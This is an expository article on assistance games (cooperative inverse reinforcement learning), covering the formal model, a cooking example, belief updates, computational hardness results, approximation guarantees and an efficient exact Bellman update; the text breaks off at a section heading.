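# Planning in assistance games: how far exact solutions scale, and the approximations used instead

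## What an assistance game is and what it means to solve one

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work on a task together and share one reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Researchers use it to study value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on what its users want when they cannot fully specify it. The assistant learns about the person's goal from what she does, and has to start helping before it has finished learning.

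*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game its best-known form and its original name, usually shortened to CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of watching a person act and working out which reward would make her behaviour optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using it for alignment. First, if the person wants coffee, an assistant that simply adopts the reward it infers will want coffee for itself, when it ought to want her to have coffee. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the technique assumes the person does her task efficiently while the machine watches, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted help tomorrow would slow down, explain the steps and show where she keeps the spare supplies. In an assistance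 game both players earn the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, without anyone adding these as separate aims.

### The cooking game

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the game with a cooking example. A human and an assistant prepare a meal from meat, bread and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). On every turn, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient or does nothing. If they make the dish she wanted, both receive a reward of 1. Otherwise both receive 0. She cannot tell the assistant which dish she wants, a rule Malik and colleagues adopted to imitate the difficulty people have specifying what they want. The assistant initially considers the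 two dishes equally likely and can learn which one she wants only from her actions.

Only the soup contains tomatoes, so a human who wants soup can show that she wants it on her first turn by adding them. No single ingredient shows that she wants a sandwich, because every sandwich ingredient is also in the soup. The sandwich needs nothing that the soup doesn't, except a second portion of bread.

### The formal definition

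Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the following parts:

- S, the set of world states. In the kitchen a state is the amount of each ingredient prepared so far.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant. With three ingredients each player has four, counting "do nothing".
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the next state is s′ after the two actions.
- Θ, the set of possible goals, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the shared reward when the goal is θ.
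- P₀(s, θ), the distribution from which chance draws the starting state and the goal. Both players know it.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Only the human observes θ. On each turn, both players see the current state, act at the same time, and then see what the other did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses a variant in which the human moves first each turn, so the assistant can react to a clue about θ in the same turn.

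A policy, or strategy, is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy πᴴ may use the goal. The assistant's policy πᴿ may use only the states and actions it has seen. The quantity that both players want to make large is their joint expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

E is the average over starting states, goals, chance events in the world and any randomness in the two policies. Because J averages over goals, if the two dishes are equally likely, a pair of cooks who always make soup can earn at most half of what is possible. With γ = 0.9, a dish finished one turn later is worth a tenth less.

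### What the assistant believes

If the assistant knew the goal and the human followed a known rule, the assistant's problem would be a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent that makes a sequence of decisions and can observe the whole state. If part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent in a POMDP plans from a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and updates that belief as it receives observations. In the kitchen, the assistant can see the ingredients but not the human's goal, so its belief consists of the probabilities of sandwich and soup, which it updates by observing the human's actions.

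An assistance game has two decision-makers, so it is a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share a reward but act on different information. In a general Dec-POMDP, each agent may have seen things the others missed and has to reason about what they know. An assistance game is simpler because the only private information is the goal, which the human knows from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief.

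The assistant updates its belief about the human's goal by Bayes' rule. When the human takes action aᴴ in state s, the assistant multiplies its probability for each goal θ by πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability that a human with that goal would take that action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This requires a human model, a rule that predicts her action from the state and the goal. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). She acts at random when β = 0 and chooses her best actions more reliably as β grows, though she still makes some mistakes at any finite β.

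Suppose that β is 2 and that the human chooses as if she were cooking alone. Give an action the value 1 if it brings her dish closer and 0 if it does not. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, a human who wants soup has three actions of weight 7.39 and one of weight 1, and she prepares tomatoes with probability 7.39/23.2, or 0.32. If she wants a sandwich, only two actions carry the larger weight, and the probability of tomatoes is 1/16.8, or 0.06. An assistant that began at even odds and sees tomatoes now puts the probability of soup at 0.32/(0.32 + 0.06), about 0.84. The same sum for her other possible first actions gives:

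| Her first action | Probability if she wants a sandwich | Probability if she wants soup | Belief in soup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Bread | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Meat | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

A more rational human makes soup easier to infer but hardly helps with the sandwich. At β = 5, picking tomatoes raises the belief in soup to 0.99, while picking bread raises the belief in a sandwich only to 0.60. That is the maximum, because a perfectly rational solo cook picks bread half the time for a sandwich (bread or meat) and a third of the time for soup (bread, meat or tomatoes), and ½ / (½ + ⅓) = 0.6.

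Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling, and they show in a block-building game that it can lead the assistant to build the wrong shape. The human wants one of two shapes. At a certain point, one shape allows two equally good next placements and the other allows only one of them. If the assistant gives the more restrictive shape a prior probability of b, seeing the placement that fits both shapes raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half when b is below one third. In that case, if the human wants the more restrictive shape, the assistant finishes the other one whichever of the two placements she makes.

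### The best pair and the best response

"Solving" an assistance game can mean two things. One is finding the pair of policies, πᴴ and πᴿ, that together maximize J. The other is taking a model of the human's policy as given and finding the best response to it, which is the assistant policy that earns the most reward when paired with that human.

Malik and colleagues computed the best pair for the kitchen. In it, the assistant starts with meat, and the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. The human's behaviour is called pedagogic when she chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, and the assistant's matching way of interpreting them is called pragmatic. After the same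 pause, an assistant that used the solo-cook model from the table would raise its belief in a sandwich only from 0.50 to 0.58, whereas the assistant in the best pair raises it to 1.

That example also shows why best pairs are hard to compute. As Lazarski and Fisac stress, what the assistant should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done with another goal. Her policy depends in turn on how the assistant will respond. A planner looking for the best pair therefore has to choose, on every turn, both an action for the assistant and a decision rule for the human, which is a table with one action for each goal. With two recipes and four actions there are 16 such tables, and pairing each with one of the assistant's own four actions gives 64 combinations.

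Fixing the human model removes this loop. The assistant knows before planning how likely each human action is under each goal, so it can treat her as part of the environment and her actions as evidence about the goal. In the kitchen, this reduces the choices per turn from 64 to 4. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a one-agent POMDP, which they call an assistance POMDP. Any method for POMDPs then applies, including reinforcement learning algorithms that train neural networks by trial and error. The one-agent problem can still be very hard in the worst case.

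An assistant that best-responds to a fixed model of the human ignores how she would adapt to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the resulting loss with a two-step example about office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant best-responds to a human who always maximizes her own immediate reward. Such a human makes two staples whenever θ is below one half, so an assistant that sees two staples estimates θ at about 0.25 and makes 90 more. If θ is actually 0.49 and she behaves as modelled, they end up with 92 staples worth 0.51 each, or 46.9 in all. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 at once, but the assistant infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each,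 for a total of 51. Making one of each gives a higher total for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, so in that range she has a reason to abandon the behaviour to which the assistant's policy is the best response.

Even in small games, the human and assistant can do much worse when the human acts as if alone. Using games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, Malik and colleagues compared the best pair of policies with a pair in which the human cooks as if alone and the assistant best-responds to her. The best pair produced the right dish every time, while the other pair failed in up to half of the cases. In these simulations, however, the human played her half of the best pair without error. A real cook who doesn't know the convention gets no benefit from an assistant that treats her pauses as signals.

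A modeled human can also make mistakes and still adapt to the assistant. Malik and colleagues model the human as Boltzmann-rational over values that already account for the assistant's future plan. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simpler human policy that depends only on the state and the goal. They cite the 2016 paper as showing that an optimal human policy of this form exists. That seems stronger than what the paper proves, since its theorem also lets policies depend on the assistant's belief. The difference matters for teaching, because a human whose actions ignore that belief cannot stop explaining once the assistant has understood.

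Finding the optimal pair also does not settle how a real person and a real assistant should play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her goal. In the soup example, after the assistant adds meat and the human adds tomatoes, they still need one portion of bread and one more of tomatoes. Either player can add the bread while the other adds the tomatoes, and both plans are optimal. But if each player follows a different plan, they may both add bread and spoil the dish.

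In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play many rounds, each running their own learning algorithm. The benchmark is the reward that the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Their algorithms approach a fraction 1 − 1/e of that benchmark, about 63 per cent, and they prove that no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction. This differs from computing the best pair of policies in advance, and it requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm too.

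### Where the two versions came from

The fixed-human version is the older one. In a 2007 conference paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the user's goal, which is also the idea behind the later assistance POMDP. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the name hidden-goal MDP and studied how hard such problems are. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) gave the full treatment in a journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper. Their definition of the problem includes the user's policy, along with the states and rewards, and this policy "need not be optimal in any sense". The user and the assistant take turns. Fern and colleagues picture the problem as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal. The assistant is placed in one of them at random without knowing which. The goals they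 had in mind were everyday ones, such as the dish a user wants to cook or the folder she wants to open on her computer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of their game and say the key difference is how the human is modeled. Fern and colleagues treat her as part of the environment, while the 2016 paper makes her a second decision-maker, which gives her a reason to teach the assistant. Researchers now use the name "assistance game" for both lines of work, so a claim to have solved one may refer to either problem. Malik and colleagues compute policies for both the human and the assistant, while Laidlaw and colleagues, like Fern and colleagues, compute only the assistant's response to a given human.

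### How to measure the size of a game

Claims about scale need units. Four measures describe how big an assistance game is, and the kitchen with two recipes, three ingredients and two turns (the fewest that allow a soup) has these values:

| Measure | Value in the two-turn kitchen |
|---|---|
| Goals, \|Θ\| | 2 |
| World states, \|S\| | 35 possible combinations of ingredients |
| Actions, \|Aᴴ\| and \|Aᴿ\| | 4 for each player |
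| Horizon, the number of turns | 2 |

The assistant's belief contains one probability for each goal, so its length equals the number of goals. The horizon determines how many sequences of actions are possible. Two players with four actions each can combine them in 16 ways in one turn, 256 ways over two turns and about a trillion ways over ten.

An assistance game can be large on one measure and small on another. One version of the kitchen game that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states, but their experiments used only a handful of recipes. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had around ten goals or fewer, while their Minecraft building game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and over 20,000 actions.

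## Why exact solutions are out of reach in general

The two-turn kitchen game is small enough to solve by hand, but few other assistance games are. The computation needed for an exact solution grows with the number of goals and, much faster, with the number of turns. Both kinds of growth are easiest to see when the two-player game is rewritten as a single-agent problem.

### One planner in place of two players

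Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two decision-makers with an imaginary coordinator who instructs them both, an idea they adapt from a 2013 result by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis about Dec-POMDPs in general. The coordinator sees only what both players can see. On each turn it tells the assistant which action to take. It can't do the same for the human, because her best action may depend on her goal, which is hidden from the coordinator. Instead it gives her a decision rule, a table that lists an action for each possible goal, and she takes the action listed for hers. The coordinator then sees what she did and can rule out every goal for which the table lists a different action.

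In the best pair of policies for the kitchen example, the human's opening table lists tomatoes for soup and "do nothing" for a sandwich, so the robot can tell from her first move which dish she wants. If the table listed bread for both dishes, the robot could not infer the dish from that move, however rational she was.

The coordinator is a single agent with a hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| × |Θ| possible values (70 in the two-turn kitchen). That number stays fixed because the goal is the only private information in an assistance game. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track everything each agent had privately observed, and that record grows every turn.

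The price of the reduction is a larger set of actions. A table has |Θ| rows, and each row can hold any of the human's |Aᴴ| actions, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible tables. The coordinator combines one of them with one of the assistant's actions:

number of coordinator actions = |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

If each player has three actions, this comes to 3² × 3 = 27 for two goals, 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 for six, and about ten billion for twenty. Doubling the assistant's actions only doubles the count, but each additional goal multiplies it by the number of human actions. In the Minecraft game, with its 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, the number of tables would have more than 10³⁹⁹ digits even if the human had only two actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their reduced problem has a much larger action space and may still be very challenging. Malik and colleagues later found an update that needs less computation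 because it removes the tables from the search, without losing optimality, but the problem still grows with the number of turns.

### What a planner has to store

A plan for a POMDP is a conditional plan, because the agent learns as it goes. It consists of an action to take now and a further plan for each observation that may follow. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the human follows a fixed rule and the assistant prepares meat now. If the human prepares bread or tomatoes, the assistant prepares more of the same ingredient; if she prepares meat, it does nothing.

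How good a plan is depends on the hidden state. The α-vector of a plan is the list of its values, one for each hidden state x. For a plan that starts with action a,

α(x) = R(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′, z | x, a) · α_z(x′)

The sum runs over every next hidden state x′ and every observation z, and α_z is the α-vector of the plan the agent follows after observing z. The value of the whole plan to an agent with belief b is Σ b(x) α(x), the average of the entries of α weighted by the belief. A finite list of vectors therefore determines the value of the best plan at every one of the infinitely many possible beliefs.

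Suppose that one turn remains in the kitchen and the players have already prepared one portion of meat and one of bread. A sandwich needs one more bread, and soup needs two tomatoes. With the world state known, each α-vector comes down to two numbers, the value if she wants a sandwich and the value if she wants soup. The coordinator has 64 one-turn plans:

- Eight of them have the vector (1, 0). In four, the assistant adds the bread while the human does nothing if she wants a sandwich. In the other four the roles are reversed.
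- Four have the vector (0, 1). In these the assistant adds tomatoes and so does the human if she wants soup.
- The remaining 52 have the vector (0, 0), because they produce the right dish in neither case.

No plan has the vector (1, 1), because no single action by the assistant suits both dishes. If p is the probability of soup, the best value is the larger of p and 1 − p. The graph of this value against p is a V, with a minimum of one half at p = 1/2. Larger problems have more lines and more dimensions, but for any finite number of turns the graph of the best value still consists of flat pieces, one for each α-vector that is best somewhere.

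The standard exact method, value iteration, works backwards from the last turn. It computes the vectors for all one-turn plans, uses them to build the two-turn plans, and continues until it reaches the first turn.

### How the number of plans grows

A conditional plan for T turns contains one action for the first turn, one for each possible observation on the second, one for each pair of observations on the third, and so on. If there are |O| observations, the plan has this many slots to fill:

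1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(T−1) = (|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1)

Each slot can hold any of the |A| actions, so the number of plans is |A| raised to that power:

number of plans = |A|^((|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1))

For the coordinator, A is the set of table-and-action pairs, and the observations are the human's actions. If chance also affects the world, the players see different outcomes and the plan needs still more branches. With three actions for each player and no chance events, the numbers are:

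| Turns | Slots in a plan | Plans with 2 goals | Plans with 6 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 2,187 |
| 2 | 4 | 531,441 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 13 | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁴³ |
| 4 | 40 | 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ | 3.9 × 10¹³³ |

A computer that evaluated a billion plans per second would need about 128 years for the three-turn game with two goals. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows how this growth happens at each step. If the previous step left a set Γ of vectors, the next can produce |A| × |Γ|^|O| of them. In this game, each extra turn cubes the number of plans and multiplies the result by 27. Adding turns multiplies the number of decision points in a plan, whereas adding goals increases the number of options at each one.

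A solver can discard most of these plans because their vectors are dominated, meaning that at every belief some other vector is at least as good. In the kitchen example, a solver needs only two of the 64 vectors. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual test, a linear program that finds the belief at which a vector beats all the others by the widest margin. If that margin isn't positive, the solver drops the vector.

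Many of the plans in the table are duplicates. When there are only two goals, a decision rule specifies at most two different human actions, so at least one of the three branches that follow it can never occur. Plans that differ only in such a branch have identical α-vectors. Counting each set of duplicates once reduces the three-turn total from 4.1 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.2 billion. But Hauskrecht reports that identifying all the useful vectors is computationally intractable. The linear program can quickly test a single vector on a given list, but the list can be exponentially long before any vectors are removed.

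A planner that knows its starting belief can also work forwards. An assistance game specifies this belief, and only finitely many others can follow from it in a given number of turns, so the planner can lay out every possible history as a tree and work out the best choice at each point. In the example with 27 actions and three observations, each turn multiplies the number of histories by 81, giving 531,441 after three turns and about 10¹⁹ after ten. This growth is exponential, but far slower than the growth in the number of plans. Hauskrecht also describes a combined method that computes vectors for the last few turns and searches forwards through the earlier ones.

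The table of plans shows how much work one method can require, but a cleverer method might avoid most of it. Proving that assistance games are hard therefore takes a different kind of argument, one that rules out any such method.

### What complexity theory establishes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Four classes matter here:

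- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some fixed power of the input size.
- NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains those for which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

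Each class includes the ones listed before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different, though nobody has proved it. P and NEXP provably differ.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding an optimal policy for an MDP is P-complete for finite-horizon, infinite-horizon discounted, and infinite-horizon average-cost problems. They also proved that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partially observed, and they describe this problem as even less likely to have a polynomial-time algorithm than the NP-complete problems.

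Without a final turn, there may be no algorithm that solves the problem. Hauskrecht cites a 1999 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that the decision problem for POMDPs with a discounted infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, their proof covers all the main criteria for judging policies and applies even to agents that observe nothing.

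For discounted problems, the difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer, since a planner can ignore distant turns and still be almost right. If γ is 0.9 and the reward per turn is at most 1, everything after turn 66 adds less than 0.01 to the total. But 66 turns is far too many for the methods above, and Hauskrecht notes that even approximating POMDP solutions to a guaranteed precision is intractable in general.

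Dec-POMDPs are harder still. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2002 result that solving them is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a finite horizon. The completeness proof assumes a horizon shorter than the number of states. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, the problem is provably intractable, and known methods may need doubly exponential time. With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, although Bernstein and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time.

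An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, but the NEXP result does not apply to it because the coordinator can plan for both agents. A planner can search the tree of histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory. There are exponentially many possible decision rules, but each one on the branch takes only |Θ| entries to write down. If the horizon is no longer than the number of states, polynomial memory is therefore enough and the game is in PSPACE, although the search still takes exponential time.

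Even when the human's policy is fixed, the problem is still hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues prove that choosing the assistant's optimal action in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even if the world is deterministic. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, specifies that the horizon is finite. Computing the best response to a known human policy is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as solving finite-horizon POMDPs in general. The problem no longer includes decision rules, but the assistant still has to consider every way the evidence about the goal might unfold.

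Fern and Tadepalli also look for easier versions of the problem. In their helper-action MDPs, the human accepts the assistant's action when it is useful and can easily ignore it when it is not. Some classes of these problems are still PSPACE-complete, others are NP-complete, and one has a polynomial-time solution. An assistant whose mistakes carry no penalty has less reason to plan around its uncertainty, but this restriction alone doesn't make the problem easy.

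Another way to make the problem easier might be to search only for policies small enough to store. The PSPACE result allows policies of any size, and an optimal one may need a separate entry for each of exponentially many histories. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that, for finite-horizon POMDPs, calculating a small policy's expected reward is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution efficiently if it can call a solver for PP problems. Limiting the policy's size lowers the difficulty, but researchers still don't expect the problem to be tractable.

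### What these results imply for a particular game

A hardness proof is about a whole family of problems. If finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete and PSPACE differs from P, then no algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time, but this doesn't determine how long any particular one takes. The two-turn kitchen, for example, belongs to a hard family, yet its optimal solution fits in a sentence. Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence about typical cases, because the instances a proof relies on can be very unlike anything a designer would want to build.

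Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of games that are much easier than the worst case. They split the game into a present step, in which the assistant is uncertain of the human's goal, and a later phase, in which it knows it. This split is usually too optimistic, but it is exact if the human and the assistant can each independently work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, because the human's next action then reveals her goal. The rest of the game is an MDP in which the two players act as one, and MDPs can be solved in polynomial time.

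Even a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow, because the input to these problems lists every state separately. A short description of the ingredients defines Malik and colleagues' large kitchen game, but the game has ten billion states, and even an algorithm that took time proportional to the number of states would have to process them all. For the Minecraft game, such an algorithm would not finish in any practical amount of time.

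The results rule out an exact solver that is fast on every assistance game, unless some widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong. To solve a large game, a designer has to exploit some special feature of it or accept a suboptimal solution.

### A repeated one-round game with a guarantee

An approximate solution is more useful if it comes with a guarantee of how much reward it secures. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove one, the share of 1 − 1/e or about 63 per cent mentioned earlier, for a simplified game. Each round has three steps:

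1. The human learns her preference for the round, θ, one of N possibilities, and takes one of M_H actions.
2. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and replies with one of M_A actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the two actions and the preference.

The human and the assistant play T rounds. The human's preference may change every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The human's policy maps each of N preferences to one of M_H actions, so there are M_H^N possible human policies. The assistant's policy maps each human action to one of M_A replies, so there are M_A^(M_H) possible assistant policies. This gives M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies, which is 19,683 for six preferences and three actions each, and 10²⁰ for ten preferences and ten actions each.

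If the human's table is known, the assistant's best replies are easy to compute. For each human action, the assistant works out the probabilities of the preferences that could have led to it, then picks the reply with the highest expected reward. The hard part is choosing both tables together, which amounts to agreeing on what each action should mean.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this is hard even if the human's actions don't affect the reward and serve only as signals. Suppose the assistant can serve one of several set menus, each suiting some of the human's possible tastes. The human can communicate only by holding up one of k coloured cards. Whatever the two agree the cards mean, the assistant can use at most k menus, one for each card. Finding the best pair of policies therefore means choosing the k menus that together suit the most tastes. This is the maximum coverage problem,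 and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the optimum is NP-hard.

A planner that starts with the most popular menu can miss the best pair. In a small example, there are two cards and six equally likely tastes. Menu A suits tastes 1, 2, 4 and 5, menu B suits 1, 2 and 3, and menu C suits 4, 5 and 6. The planner picks A first and can then add only one more taste, for a total of five, while B and C together cover all six.

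In the example, menu C adds three tastes to an empty selection but only one to a selection that already contains A. A function with such diminishing returns is called submodular, and the guarantee depends on this property. To extend it to the general game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first remove the human's table from the search, since they can work out her best action under each preference for any assistant policy. They then represent the assistant's policy as a set of pairs, one for each human action, containing that action and the assistant's reply. Under a given preference, the value of a set is the reward of its best pair. This value is submodular, and algorithms already exist for maximizing submodular functions when only one item may be chosen from each group.

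The algorithm allows fractional choices, such as a red card that means half menu B and half menu C, because the best mixture is much easier to find than the best whole choice. It then rounds each card to a single menu at random, in proportion to the fractions, which loses some of the value. Suppose k cards each give a weight of 1/k to menus that suit a particular taste. If the draws are independent, all of them miss that taste with probability (1 − 1/k)^k. This is 0.25 for two cards and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows. The share of the value that survives rounding is never less than 1 − 1/e. The paper's rounding method is more elaborate but has the same guarantee.

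### Learning to coordinate

So far a single planner has chosen both policies. In the actual game the human and the assistant learn separately, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the players' joint performance by assistance regret. For a share α between 0 and 1, this is α times the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, minus the total reward the players actually earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, any average shortfall per round from α times the best pair's reward shrinks towards zero.

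The human knows her preference, so after each round she can work out the reward that every other combination of actions would have earned, while the assistant sees only the reward of the combination they played. In the proposed scheme, the human privately runs the central planner's algorithm and plays her half of its current policy pair. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, which tries out replies and shifts towards those that earn more reward.

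Whenever the human's planner changes its policy pair, the assistant must relearn what her actions mean. The human therefore needs an algorithm that rarely switches, and the assistant needs one that adapts quickly when she does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues limit the number of switches to about √(M_A M_H T), up to logarithmic factors. For α = 1 − 1/e, the total regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4).

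The players can reduce regret over T rounds to roughly √T by agreeing on a code beforehand. When the human's policy changes, she plays a secret random string of actions as an alarm, then uses further actions to spell out the assistant's new policy. If each player has four actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 rounds and the policy takes another four. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can make regret grow more slowly with T.

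Each round takes polynomial time to compute, but the regret bound may be informative only in very long games. If the constants hidden in the notation are set to 1 and each player has four actions, the bound for players without a code drops below T, the most anyone could earn, only after about 30 billion rounds. Actual regret could be far smaller than the bound.

The matching limit holds unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may wrongly answer no, with limited probability, but never wrongly answers yes. Most researchers believe that RP is smaller than NP. Suppose an efficient pair of learners achieved sublinear regret for some share above 1 − 1/e, with a bound polynomial in the size of the game. One could then turn any coverage problem into a game, draw preferences at random and let the learners play. If k sets cover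 everything, then with at least some constant probability the learners at some point play a pair of policies good enough to show it. If no k sets come close, no such pair exists. This procedure would be an RP algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which would imply RP = NP.

The guarantee also depends on fixing the preferences in advance. If an adversary can choose each preference after studying the earlier rounds, the players may never do as well as the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the assistant has to name the preference. The best fixed pair is right at least two thirds of the time. But the players randomize independently, so there is always some preference that they identify with probability at most one half. If the adversary chooses such a preference every round, the players average at least one sixth of a point per round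 less than the best fixed pair, however long they play.

### What the one-round model leaves out

The model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues lacks several features of a full assistance game. It has no world state, so nothing that happens in one round affects what is possible in the next. The human's preference may also change between rounds, so the assistant has to identify it each round from a single action. Over time the assistant learns a convention, what the human's actions tend to mean, rather than the one fixed goal it would learn in a full game. The assistant also sees its reward after every round, whereas in the coordinator's POMDP the only evidence about the goal is the human's behaviour.

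Because of these differences, the 63 per cent guarantee does not extend to full assistance games, but the hardness result does. A two-turn game can reproduce a single round if the human's action counts only on the first turn, the assistant's counts only on the second, and the world state records the human's action. A method that efficiently found a pair of policies worth more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in every such game would also solve the coverage problem. Allowing more turns and a richer world cannot make the general problem easier. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list extensions still to be worked out, including long interactions under one fixed preference and games in which the assistant has private information.

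## An exact method that removes one exponential factor

The coordinator does not observe the human's goal, so it has to consider every possible decision rule, which is a table listing the human's action for each goal. The human knows her goal, so she only ever uses one row of the table. Malik and colleagues used this fact to remove the tables from the search. Once a planner has fixed the assistant's behavior, it can compute the human's best action under each goal directly.

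### The modified Bellman update

Each step of value iteration is a Bellman update, which computes the value of acting now from the values of everything that may follow. Suppose the planner is evaluating a plan in which the assistant takes action aᴿ now and the human follows the table δ. If her goal is θ, she takes the action a = δ(θ), and the assistant then follows the plan it has prepared for that action. Write α_a for the α-vector of this continuation. In world state s and under goal θ, the whole plan is worth

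α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, aᴿ) · α_a(s′, θ), where a = δ(θ)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. The reward depends only on the state and the goal, as in the cooking game.

This formula uses only one row of the table. If the human wants soup, the action listed for a sandwich doesn't matter. The planner can therefore fill in the rows one at a time, choosing the action with the highest value in each. The resulting vector is at least as high in every entry as any other table's vector, so no other table is better at any belief. The older method builds vectors for all the tables, though only the best one is needed.

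The value of one human action, given the assistant's plan, is her Q-value for that action:

Q(a; s, θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, aᴿ) · α_a(s′, θ)

For a rational human, the modified update is

α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ maxₐ Q(a; s, θ)

With six goals and three human actions, the planner compares 18 Q-values in each world state instead of evaluating 729 tables. The number of actions it must consider on each turn falls from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|.

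An assistance POMDP fixes the probabilities of the human's actions in advance. In this method, the planner computes those probabilities during planning, and they depend on the assistant plan it is evaluating. Malik and colleagues describe the result as a POMDP whose dynamics vary over time. Because the human still adapts to the assistant, the solution can include teaching.

Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy for any assistance game with a rational human. They also prove that the update cuts the time and memory for a single step of value iteration by a factor of about |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

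The solver can also still discard dominated plans between steps. The human's action gives the assistant a belief over the goals that would lead her to take it, and the assistant can switch to the best continuation for that belief. The switch cannot leave a rational human worse off, because raising the value of one of her options never lowers the value of her best option.

### One backup in the kitchen

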